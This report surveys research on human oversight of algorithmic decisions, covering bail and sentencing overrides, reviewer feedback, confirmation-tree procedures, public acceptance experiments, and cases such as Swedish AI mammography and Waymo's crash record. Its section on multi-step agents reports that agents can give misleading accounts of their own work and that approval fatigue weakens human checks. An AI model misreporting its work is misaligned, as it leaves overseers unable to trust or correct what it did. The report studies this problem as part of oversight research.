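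Green collected evidence of both mistakes for his survey of 41 oversight policies. Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". An agency can satisfy the first kind with a token signature. The second kind lets officials overrule the algorithm, which they tend to do badly. Policies of the third kind usually add that officials should understand the algorithm and not depend on it, but include little guidance on how to do this.

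Two of Green's examples come from the field. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Staff in Allegheny County did better with their child maltreatment tool and overrode many of its errors. It may have helped that they had spoken to the person who reported the concern, so they had information besides the score. Green treats Allegheny as an exception, but it shows that human review doesn't inevitably fail.

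A reviewer may also follow a recommendation because it protects her from blame. Albright, an economist, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges who release a defendant on an algorithm's advice are blamed less if the defendant commits a crime. If so, telling judges to stay alert won't be enough, because an alert judge may still prefer the choice that is safer for her.

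These findings suggest that review is hard to fix by telling people to trust the machine more or less. A reviewer who becomes more sceptical will correct more errors but also change more correct outputs to wrong ones. To raise accuracy with a good system, reviewers need to get better at telling its errors from its correct outputs.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

Bail hearings offer a rare chance to measure, in real decisions, whether human reviewers catch an algorithm's errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where an algorithm gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention. Judges there are supposed to release most defendants while limiting the number who miss court or get arrested again. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release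 and 54% of the recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Comparing misconduct rates among released defendants would be misleading. A lenient judge will see more misconduct because she releases riskier people, and nobody knows what detained defendants would have done. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the defendants lenient judges released to estimate how those detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They could then estimate, for each judge, how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

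On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

Angelova and colleagues found that the good and bad judges treated the information in the risk score almost identically but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they paid attention to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more people, including low-risk ones, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

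A court could therefore do better by letting only its best judges overrule the algorithm, but it would struggle to identify them. The better and weaker judges had similar politics and years of experience, though the weaker ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. To tell them apart, the court would need an analysis like the researchers' and enough past cases to carry it out.

The study counts an override as bad if it leads to more misconduct, which is fair for bail because the law allows these judges to consider little else. Sentencing judges may consider more. Virginia began giving judges risk scores in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative to prison received one, and that judges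 were lenient to many young offenders with high scores.

Young people reoffend more, so these overrides look like errors if judged only as predictions. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. Young defendants' chance of going to prison rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants', but would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

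In the 2024 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac report that the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, but that imprisonment would have fallen overall if judges had always followed the scores. Judges also used their discretion in less defensible ways. In the courts where the scores had most influence, racial disparities grew, partly because judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

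### Giving reviewers a fair chance

Defenders of human review can reply that the participants in these experiments were badly prepared. Most experiments give participants one session with an unfamiliar system and never tell them which answers were right, so they cannot learn when to rely on it.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, tested this reply by reanalysing the experiments that Vaccaro and her colleagues had combined. The 370 results came from 74 studies, and participants received the correct answer after each case in only ten of them. The researchers compared the person and AI together with whichever did better alone, using standardised differences like those in Haag's review of explanations. A positive figure means the combination did better, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

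| Experiments | Participants not told the answers | Participants told the answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. Only one of the four clearly differs from zero, and it shows people doing badly when they get explanations without feedback. The most encouraging figure rests on only 24 results. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments to settle this.

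Even if feedback works, many reviewers don't get any. A radiologist may eventually see a biopsy result, but a caseworker who refuses a claim rarely finds out whether the claimant qualified. The agency could add old claims that an expert panel has already decided to the caseworker's workload, and show her the panel's answer after she has given hers. That would help her learn and would also let the agency measure her *c* and *w*, which it otherwise has to guess.

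The work itself may also need to change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work to set out four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The researchers then asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 student test answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds for each.

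Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The researchers ran only four workshops and didn't measure how many errors each method caught, but targeted checking looks better in the home-care example. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims are uncertain and contain 30 of the system's 50 errors. If the same reviewer checks only those 100, she corrects 12 errors and adds about two, so accuracy rises from 95% to 96% while she checks a tenth of the claims. In the radiology experiment, however, seeing the AI's estimate made people perform worse on the uncertain cases, so it may be better to send her those claims with the system's output hidden.

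Any redesign also has to keep working after people have used it for a year or more. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) examined 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 addressed how users' behaviour changes over time. Users may come to follow the algorithm blindly, ignore its alerts because there are too many, or gradually learn when to trust it, and a short trial can't show which of these will happen.

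Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some caseworkers always have the tool, some never do, some get it at different dates, and some lose it partway through. Comparing new and long-time users on the same date would show the effect of habit. Comparing people who lost the tool with people who never had it would show whether the former users' skills had declined. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) urges governments to test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after long use.

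### Calling a second person only when the first disagrees

A more radical redesign never asks anyone to judge the machine's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it a hybrid confirmation tree. For the home-care allowance it would work as follows:

1. A caseworker decides whether the claimant qualifies, without seeing the AI's output.
2. The AI decides the same claim separately.
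3. If the two agree, the agency issues that decision.
4. If they disagree, a second caseworker decides the claim without help from the AI, and her answer is final.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, each caseworker is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, the AI and the first caseworker agree on the right answer in 720 and on the wrong answer in 20. They disagree on the other 260, which go to the second caseworker, who gets 208 right. That makes 928 correct decisions, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

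The procedure works because both caseworkers must agree to reverse the machine. They will reverse 64% of its errors and only 4% of its correct outputs, so *c* is 16 times *w*. That is more than the nine times needed when the AI is 90% accurate, but less than the 19 times needed at 95%, where the same two caseworkers would introduce more errors than they corrected.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It was also usually more accurate than showing them the advice with an explanation. The exceptions were in a task where people were barely better than chance, which made them poor tiebreakers.

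In their data, the AI was right in 77% of cases. Under ordinary review, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people whose first answer was right kept their answer 80% of the time. These averages imply that reviewers corrected about 45% of the AI's errors and replaced about 18% of its correct outputs with wrong answers. The AI was right about 3.3 times as often as it was wrong, so the first rate had to be about 3.3 times the second for review to break even, and it was only 2.5 times. Review therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 3.5 percentage points compared with using the AI alone.

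On average, the new procedure avoided the damage that ordinary review did but was about as accurate as the AI alone. Second judges sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong, probably because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. The errors they introduced almost exactly offset the ones they corrected. The procedure should help more where people are at least as good as the AI.

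It also takes a lot of staff time. A person has to decide every case from scratch, and a second person had to decide 22% to 49% of them, depending on the task. The researchers formed their pairs of judges from answers that people had already given separately. In a real office, the second caseworker would know that a claim had reached her because of a disagreement, and might well guess which answer was the machine's.

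Still, the procedure requires the first caseworker to keep making decisions herself, so she is less likely to lose the skill the agency would need if it withdrew the system. The accuracy figures don't measure this advantage.

### Reviewing an agent that takes many steps

All of this assumes that the machine produces one output, which a person then reviews. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps with little direction, is much harder to review. Suppose an agency uses one to process home-care claims. It takes 40 steps to request medical records, read them, update the claimant's file, calculate the points and send the letter. If each step is right 99.5% of the time, and a mistake at any step spoils the result, only about 82% of claims come out right.

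A reviewer who must approve each step would have to be 199 times as likely to object to a wrong step as to a right one, and she would get 40 approval requests per claim. If she reviews only the finished letter, she needs to be four or five times as likely to object to a wrong result as to a right one. But the agent may have misread a medical record at step six, and the letter may not show it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make both kinds of review difficult. People who receive a stream of permission requests stop reading them, which the researchers call "approval fatigue". The record of what an agent did is long, technical and spread over several components, and it grows faster than anyone can read it. Agents can also produce misleading reports of their own work. Experienced programmers who supervise agents take shortcuts,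 such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

Mitchell and colleagues add that people gradually get worse at supervising automation as they do it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research, much of it about programmers or older kinds of automation rather than officials, but its account of the reviewer's task is still persuasive.

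The remedies it proposes include interfaces that make the user stop and think at important moments, shifts that rotate before attention fades, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice at doing the work unaided. The agency might let the home-care agent take routine steps without approval, but require a person to decide on anything hard to undo, such as stopping a payment. That person would need the evidence behind the step and time to read it, which limits how much the agent could speed up the process.

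### Other reasons to have a reviewer

Catching errors is only one purpose of review. Faas and colleagues distinguish practical reasons for involving a person, such as having someone to take over when a system fails, from ethical and legal ones. A reviewer may be there to hear the claimant, make an exception, or answer for the decision. The experiments on X-rays, lies and bail did not measure how well reviewers do these things, so they cannot show that reviewers fail at them.

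Some institutions will want a reviewer for these reasons even if she lowers accuracy a little. They should then be open about the extra wrong decisions that people will have to bear, which number 8.5 in every 1,000 with the reviewer in the first example. A reviewer who approves everything adds no errors, because her *w* is zero, but she also doesn't hear anyone's case or make exceptions.

An agency can often reduce this drawback by asking the reviewer whether anything about the claimant justifies departing from the points total, rather than whether the total is right, which the system may judge better than she does. The claimant whose daughter is about to move abroad would be one such case. The agency should then judge the reviewer by whether she finds such cases and whether a tribunal would agree with her. A test of how often she matches the expected total would count every justified exception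 as a mistake.

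## What makes people accept automated decisions?

An agency might keep a human reviewer, even one who slightly lowers its accuracy, because it believes people won't accept decisions from a machine alone. Researchers have tested that belief on thousands of people and measured how much accuracy, explanations and appeals matter to them.

Few of these experiments measure acceptance itself. Most record which of two systems people say they would choose, or how fair they think a procedure is. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) review 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and warn that researchers often use "perception", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably.

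### How the experiments work

Most people, if asked directly, would probably say they want decisions to be accurate, explained and open to appeal. That doesn't reveal which of these they would give up to get another. A conjoint experiment finds out by making them choose. For the home-care allowance, a researcher might show each person two invented systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
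| Who decides | Software alone | An official, after the software's suggestion |
| Qualified claimants wrongly refused | 10% | 30% |
| Appeal to a person | Yes | No |

The person picks one system and then sees another pair. A computer sets every feature at random, so systems with an appeal are, on average, no more accurate and no more likely to involve an official than systems without one. If people choose systems with an appeal 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time, the appeal has an average effect of 0.16. Researchers can calculate the effect of each other feature from the same choices.

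The effect of 0.16 for appeals combines how many people want them with how strongly they want them, so a determined minority can produce a positive effect even if most people would slightly prefer no appeals. The size of an effect also depends on the options shown. Cutting errors from 30% to 10% will change more choices than cutting them from 12% to 10%.

In a vignette experiment, each person reads a short account of a decision and rates it. The researchers vary a detail between groups, such as who made the decision.

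Neither method can show how people react when an agency refuses them something. Participants don't lose their income or their medicine. They also see error rates in a table, whereas Marie Noon had a letter and no way of knowing how often Michigan's software was wrong about people like her. Someone who values an appeal in a survey may feel differently after waiting four months for one.

### How much accuracy counts

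Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. All participants compared systems for deciding work visa applications, then systems for parking permits. For the permits, half considered a policy that left local officials little discretion, and half considered one that left them a lot.

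Accuracy and cost had the largest effects on which system people chose. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% increased the probability that people chose a system by 18 percentage points for visas and by 11 to 15 points for parking. Raising the cost of each application from £10 to £100 reduced that probability by 8 points for visas and 18 for parking. Removing the right to appeal reduced it by 9 to 12 points. Increasing the official's share of the decision from nothing to 75% raised it by at most 4 points. Horvath and colleagues had expected people to tolerate a less accurate or more expensive system if officials were more involved, but found little evidence of this.

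German research also found that performance mattered most. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, König and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people to choose between two algorithms or reject both. The algorithms predicted either burglaries or skin cancer. They differed in the share of cases they predicted, their yearly cost to each household, whether anyone outside the software company could examine them, and whether the people affected had a say in the design.

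In a study by König and colleagues, participants valued transparency about as much as predicting four more of every 100 burglaries or cancers when the algorithms predicted few of them, and about six more when they predicted most. They conclude that people will trade away transparency for small gains in effectiveness.

Those gains may not be small. Predicting nine burglaries in 100 instead of five nearly doubles the software's success, and if software predicts 91 cancers in 100 instead of 85, it misses nine people instead of 15. A person could care a good deal about transparency and still think those six cancers matter more. Participants also saw no figures for false alarms. Police software can predict more burglaries by flagging more streets, and residents who knew that might have been keener to have an outsider examine it.

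### How much it matters who decides

Human involvement mattered far more in a newer American experiment than in the British one. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 job seekers eight times each which of two hiring systems they would rather face. Having a person rather than AI alone make the final decision raised the chance that they chose a system by 27 percentage points. Cutting the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points, and the two effects are statistically indistinguishable.

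*What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (Haim and Yogev, 2025) found a similar concern with procedure among 1,213 American adults who judged proposals for algorithms in government programmes. People found a proposal more acceptable if it included human involvement, an explanation of decisions, notice to those affected and the option of a hearing. Accuracy mattered most when they judged a proposal's efficiency, while the area of policy mattered most when they judged its fairness or acceptability.

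But people don't necessarily want a person to do all the work. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) gave 1,598 Americans vignettes about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four arrangements and rated its fairness from 1 to 7.

| Arrangement | Average fairness |
|---|---|
| An official decides and always analyses the case, with a computer's assessment as well | 5.20 |
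| An official decides without a computer | 4.89 |
| An official has the final say but usually relies on the computer alone | 4.84 |
| The computer decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

The difference between the two middle arrangements was small enough to be due to chance. People apparently wanted an official with real control, but an official who usually followed the computer seemed about as fair to them as one who never used it. Public opinion may therefore not prevent officials from delegating decisions in practice. All four averages were above the midpoint of the scale, so even the least popular arrangement did not seem outrageous to most people.

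People prefer combining humans and machines partly because of their beliefs about accuracy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected the arrangement they favored most to be the most accurate, which largely explained why they preferred it to officials working alone. But their dislike of a computer that nobody could override was just as strong after the researchers controlled for expected accuracy.

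Beliefs about accuracy also divide the public. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson ran a conjoint experiment on bail and bank loan decisions with about 9,000 Americans. When a person and an algorithm were described as performing equally well, people preferred the person on average. This preference came from a large group who believed that people perform better in the real world. A group of roughly the same size believed the opposite and tended to prefer the algorithm, though slightly less strongly. An agency that finds a mild average preference for officials may therefore be serving two groups with opposite preferences.

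Bansak and Paulson also found that participants gave accuracy and equal treatment about as much weight when a machine was deciding as when a person was. This counts against the idea that the public holds machines to a stricter standard of performance, but it doesn't settle whether people demand more transparency from machines.

In an experiment from Delft University of Technology, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about a loan applicant whom a bank had refused. Adding a human expert who oversaw the process did not detectably change how fair people thought the procedure was, and the results were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent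 and more biased. Yet in written comments, participants asked for more human involvement whether or not their version already had an overseer.

### Reasons and appeals

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested what a refusal letter should contain. They showed 4,250 people in Germany letters about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother seeking a bilingual daycare place and a student applying for a master's degree. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the other half saw letters that described the decision as fully automated.

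Some letters gave only the result, some added the general criteria, and the fullest also explained the individual case. One of the fullest letters said that the daycare centres the mother had chosen had no free places. Another gave a counterfactual explanation, saying that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further from home.

When letters gave no reasons, automated decisions scored almost 0.6 points lower for fairness than decisions by officials on a seven-point scale. Individual reasons raised the score of automated decisions by 1.1 to 1.2 points and that of officials' decisions by 0.7 to 0.8, which shrank the gap to about 0.2. Whether the letter explained what caused the decision or what would have changed it made no clear overall difference. These figures imply that an automated decision with individual reasons scored about 0.6 points higher than an official's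 decision without any, so the reasons affected the scores more than who had decided.

In the Delft experiment, explaining the refusal made people rate the information Kim had received more highly, while a right to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The explanation accounted for about 22% of the variation in information ratings that the other features left unexplained, and the right to contest accounted for about 14% of the corresponding variation in procedure ratings. Ratings of overall fairness were much more closely related to ratings of the procedure than to ratings of the information.

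People noticed when the bank offered an appeal but still thought Kim had little say. Yurrita and colleagues asked them whether Kim had a voice in the process, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was −1.84 when Kim could not contest the refusal and between −0.81 and −0.65 when Kim could.

American job seekers also valued appeals. The right to have a person review a rejection raised their chance of choosing a system by 16 percentage points. An explanation and the option of a human evaluation from the outset each raised it by 13 points, and an independent audit for bias raised it by 7. An audit may protect more applicants than an appeal, but an applicant can't use it to change her own result.

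Wang and colleagues then tested whether people want appeals only because appeals correct mistakes. If a system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, a perfect appeal process could reverse ten rejections for every 100 qualified applicants. At 30% it could reverse 30, so someone who cared only about mistakes should value it much more. But the appeal's effect changed by less than 0.03 between the two error rates. The effects of the audit and of human evaluation from the outset also stayed roughly the same, though the researchers could not establish this for having a person make the final decision.

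This suggests that people value an appeal partly as a sign that they are worth hearing. But participants learned only that an appeal existed, not how often it succeeded. Some may have assumed that an employer with a bad system would also run a bad appeal, and others may not have done the arithmetic.

### The findings side by side

In this table, figures with a plus sign are changes in the chance that people choose a system, unless the entry says otherwise.

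| Means | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Greater accuracy | +0.29 for American job seekers, +0.18 for British visas | In American government programmes, the area of policy mattered more for acceptability |
| A person's involvement | +0.27 for American job seekers | +0.04 at most for British permits, no detectable effect on the Delft loan |
| Reasons for the decision | About one point out of seven on fairness in German letters, +0.13 for American job seekers | On the Delft loan, mainly improved ratings of the information |
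| Appeal or review | +0.16 for American job seekers, +0.09 to +0.12 for British permits | On the Delft loan, people still thought the applicant had little say |
| Openness about the system, or an outside check on it | Worth four to six more correct predictions per 100 in Germany | +0.03 to +0.05 for British permits, +0.07 for a bias audit in American hiring |

The option to appeal has the most consistent effect. In each of these conjoint and vignette experiments that tested it, people were more likely to choose a system that allowed appeals, or rated such a system as fairer. Results for human involvement vary the most.

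### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from wording. The job seekers compared a human decision with "AI decides alone". In the British survey, even the most automated option began with "An administrator processes the application" before saying that the algorithm made 100% of the decision. Respondents could reasonably have pictured an official handling the file in every version, in which case further human involvement would make less difference to them. The human's role also differed between studies, since the Delft overseer was there to catch mistakes, while the person in the hiring experiment made the decision.

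Acceptance also depends on what is being decided. Biały and colleagues report that people tend to be more supportive of AI where it seems to extend human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights. In Britain, people preferred to limit the official's share of the decision to 25% for need-based parking permits, which gave officials the most discretion. They may have suspected that officials would favour some neighbours over others.

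Researchers also measure different things. In the British survey, the same features had larger effects on which system people chose than on how fair they thought a system was. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked separately how acceptable an AI decision would be and which way of making that decision would be best. Someone could find an AI decision acceptable and still think an official would be better, so neither question alone fully measures people's views.

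That survey ran in two waves and found that acceptance had fallen after generative AI became popular. Opinions may therefore have changed between the British research in 2019 and the American research in 2026. Nobody has repeated the British experiment with its original wording, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to time.

Finally, it may matter whether the decision affects the person answering. The job seekers were judging systems they might really face, while British residents were judging visa decisions about other people. The evidence is mixed. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want a procedure for themselves and for the public, and found no apparent difference between the answers. However, these participants only imagined that a school might reject them, which is different from actually looking for work.

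People may also feel differently about automated decisions when they can opt out. Someone who dislikes a dating app's suggestions can ignore them, but a claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments with 841 people who were choosing whom to trust with their own financial or romantic decisions. The experiments found little sign that people reject algorithms by default. Participants weighed the benefits against the control they would give up, and the balance depended on the context.

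In *Balancing Automation and Discretion*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2026) had 43 people use a simulated self-service kiosk for public services, so participants experienced a decision instead of reading about one. An agency could run a better test by randomly varying its real refusal letters and recording who appeals, who reapplies and who gives up.

### Safeguards that reassure without protecting

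An agency that wanted the most acceptance for its money might start by adding an almost meaningless sentence to its letters. Some of the German letters gave no reason except that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", which any lawful decision must. That sentence raised fairness ratings by 0.3 points for automated decisions and 0.4 for decisions made by officials. In the university's letter, when an official signed it, the sentence worked about as well as an explanation of the student's own case.

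In the German conjoint experiments, people valued having independent experts test the algorithm thoroughly about as much as having the organisation using it understand only in general terms how it worked. If public approval were the only aim, the police would also have little reason to pay for outside experts.

A human in the loop can have the same effect. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to choose between predictions from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the share was seven percentage points higher among people who could adjust its recommendations. These adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, partly because people were least likely to step in when the recommendations were worst. The participants were using the predictions, not subject to decisions based on them, but an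 agency that advertises human review runs a similar risk, because a reviewer who reassures the public may also add errors, as the bail and X-ray studies showed.

### The case for giving acceptance weight of its own

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that people's views of fairness matter in themselves because a democratic government has to respond in some way to how citizens want it to make decisions. Those views also affect how people behave. The psychologist Tom Tyler's research links fair procedures to obeying the law and cooperating with officials, and Horvath and colleagues add that people without confidence in a procedure may not use the service at all. For example, making a benefit system more accurate would not help people who distrust it too much to apply.

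This argument holds even if the public is wrong about the facts. Nobody can calculate how many extra correct decisions a hearing is worth, because the answer depends on how much people care about being heard. If citizens know how much accuracy they give up by having hearings and still want them, an official who removes hearings to improve accuracy is replacing the citizens' values with her own.

Democracies also depend on losers' consent, the willingness of people who didn't get the result they wanted to accept it as fair. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to strengthen it. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of policy issues, and a display showed those experiences alongside predicted support for each policy. In an experiment with 181 participants, all of whom saw decisions go against their preferences, using the display made people see the process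 as more legitimate and increased their trust and their understanding of others. These were collective decisions, however. Losing a home-care allowance is a more personal grievance, and other people's stories may not help a claimant accept that decision.

The democratic argument is weakest where the public judges a system that mostly affects other people. British residents chose how officials should treat visa applicants, who can't vote in Britain. In the American study of bail and loans, people could see when a system wrongly classified minority applicants or defendants more often than white ones, but they did not give this high priority. An agency that aimed only for acceptance would therefore have little reason to correct errors that fall mainly on a minority.

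### The case that only warranted trust counts

The opposing view is that acceptance is worth having only if the system deserves it. A claimant who drops a good appeal because the letter mentioned regulations saves the agency some work but gains nothing. König and colleagues found that citizens seemed unlikely to demand accountable algorithms, but insist that governments need rules to protect accountability whatever citizens think.

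A defender of acceptance can reply that some procedures are valuable even when they don't change the result. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt more fairly treated if they could give their views, even when it was too late to affect the decision. Many people want an official to hear what a decision did to them, though someone who cares only about correct outcomes would have to call the added sense of fairness an illusion.

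Honesty partly reconciles the two views. If the agency tells a claimant that it wants to hear about the effects of a refusal but can't reverse it, she can judge whether the conversation is worth having. If it lets her believe that the conversation is an appeal, her acceptance depends on a mistake, and she would probably withdraw it once she found out.

Researchers could test for this by telling some participants that appeals succeed 2% of the time and others that they succeed 60% of the time. If both groups valued appeals equally, that would be good evidence that people care about being heard. If support were much lower in the 2% group, that would suggest appeals are popular in existing experiments partly because participants assume they work. Researchers could test human review the same way, by telling participants how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many she adds.

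An agency should therefore check that a safeguard works before it measures whether people like it. It could then reasonably let the public choose between, say, a faster decision and a fuller hearing, as long as neither leaves a small group much worse off. People may notice a fault that the agency's tests missed, so low acceptance is still a useful warning. High acceptance is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because adding a sentence about the applicable regulations can raise it.

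## What happened where decisions were delegated

Most of those surveys asked people about hypothetical systems. Some real systems now have records, so we can compare what each institution delegated, which safeguards it had and what resulted.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. The trial delegated to the software the choice of which women got a second reader, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

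The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports the detection rates and a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading.

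| | With AI | Usual double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. They were the trial's main test because some are cancers that the readers missed. The rates amount to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the arrangement narrowly passed.

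The increase in the share of cancers caught is less likely to be due to chance. But it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, and some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial measured accuracy and did not establish whether fewer women die.

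This trial is the best evidence among the cases here for the view that proven performance is enough. Nobody had to explain a score to a patient, and the trial compared radiologists using the software with the existing service in ordinary clinics. It also suggests a better use of people than asking them to second-guess every output, since the software was mainly used to choose which scans needed a second reader.

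The trial tested version 1.7 of the software. A newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old one, but did no better on interval cancers. The newer version is probably an improvement, but a hospital that installs it will be using software the trial didn't test.

### Driverless cars

Waymo delegates far more to its self-driving cars. No person approves a turn or a stop, although remote staff can help a car in difficulty. The people affected include cyclists and pedestrians who never chose to take part.

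By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's own safety figures. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Its figures imply about 182 injury crashes instead of about 1,023, and about three serious ones instead of 58.

Waymo estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records, adding an allowance for unreported injury crashes and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. These choices affect the reductions it reports. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the estimated rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco. Waymo therefore reports a 90% reduction there, compared with 71% in Phoenix. The adjustments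 are reasonable, but an outsider needs to know about them before comparing cities.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, did its own calculation using crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

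For injury crashes alone, the institute found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The agreement is reassuring because the two used different methods and periods. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. Even this study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and the other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

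On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three cars had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. It stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week.

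The ban doesn't contradict the safety record, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and good results on city streets don't show how the cars handle freeway roadworks. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, similarly points out that Waymo keeps changing the software, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions.

Waymo's record therefore supports two of the five answers. It is strong evidence for letting the cars drive where they have been shown to be safe, and it shows that a regulator could stop one use without waiting for a death. Oversight was imperfect, however. California had restricted the freeway service after similar incidents in May, but the cars gradually returned from late July with a fix that turned out not to work.

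### Prescription renewals in Utah

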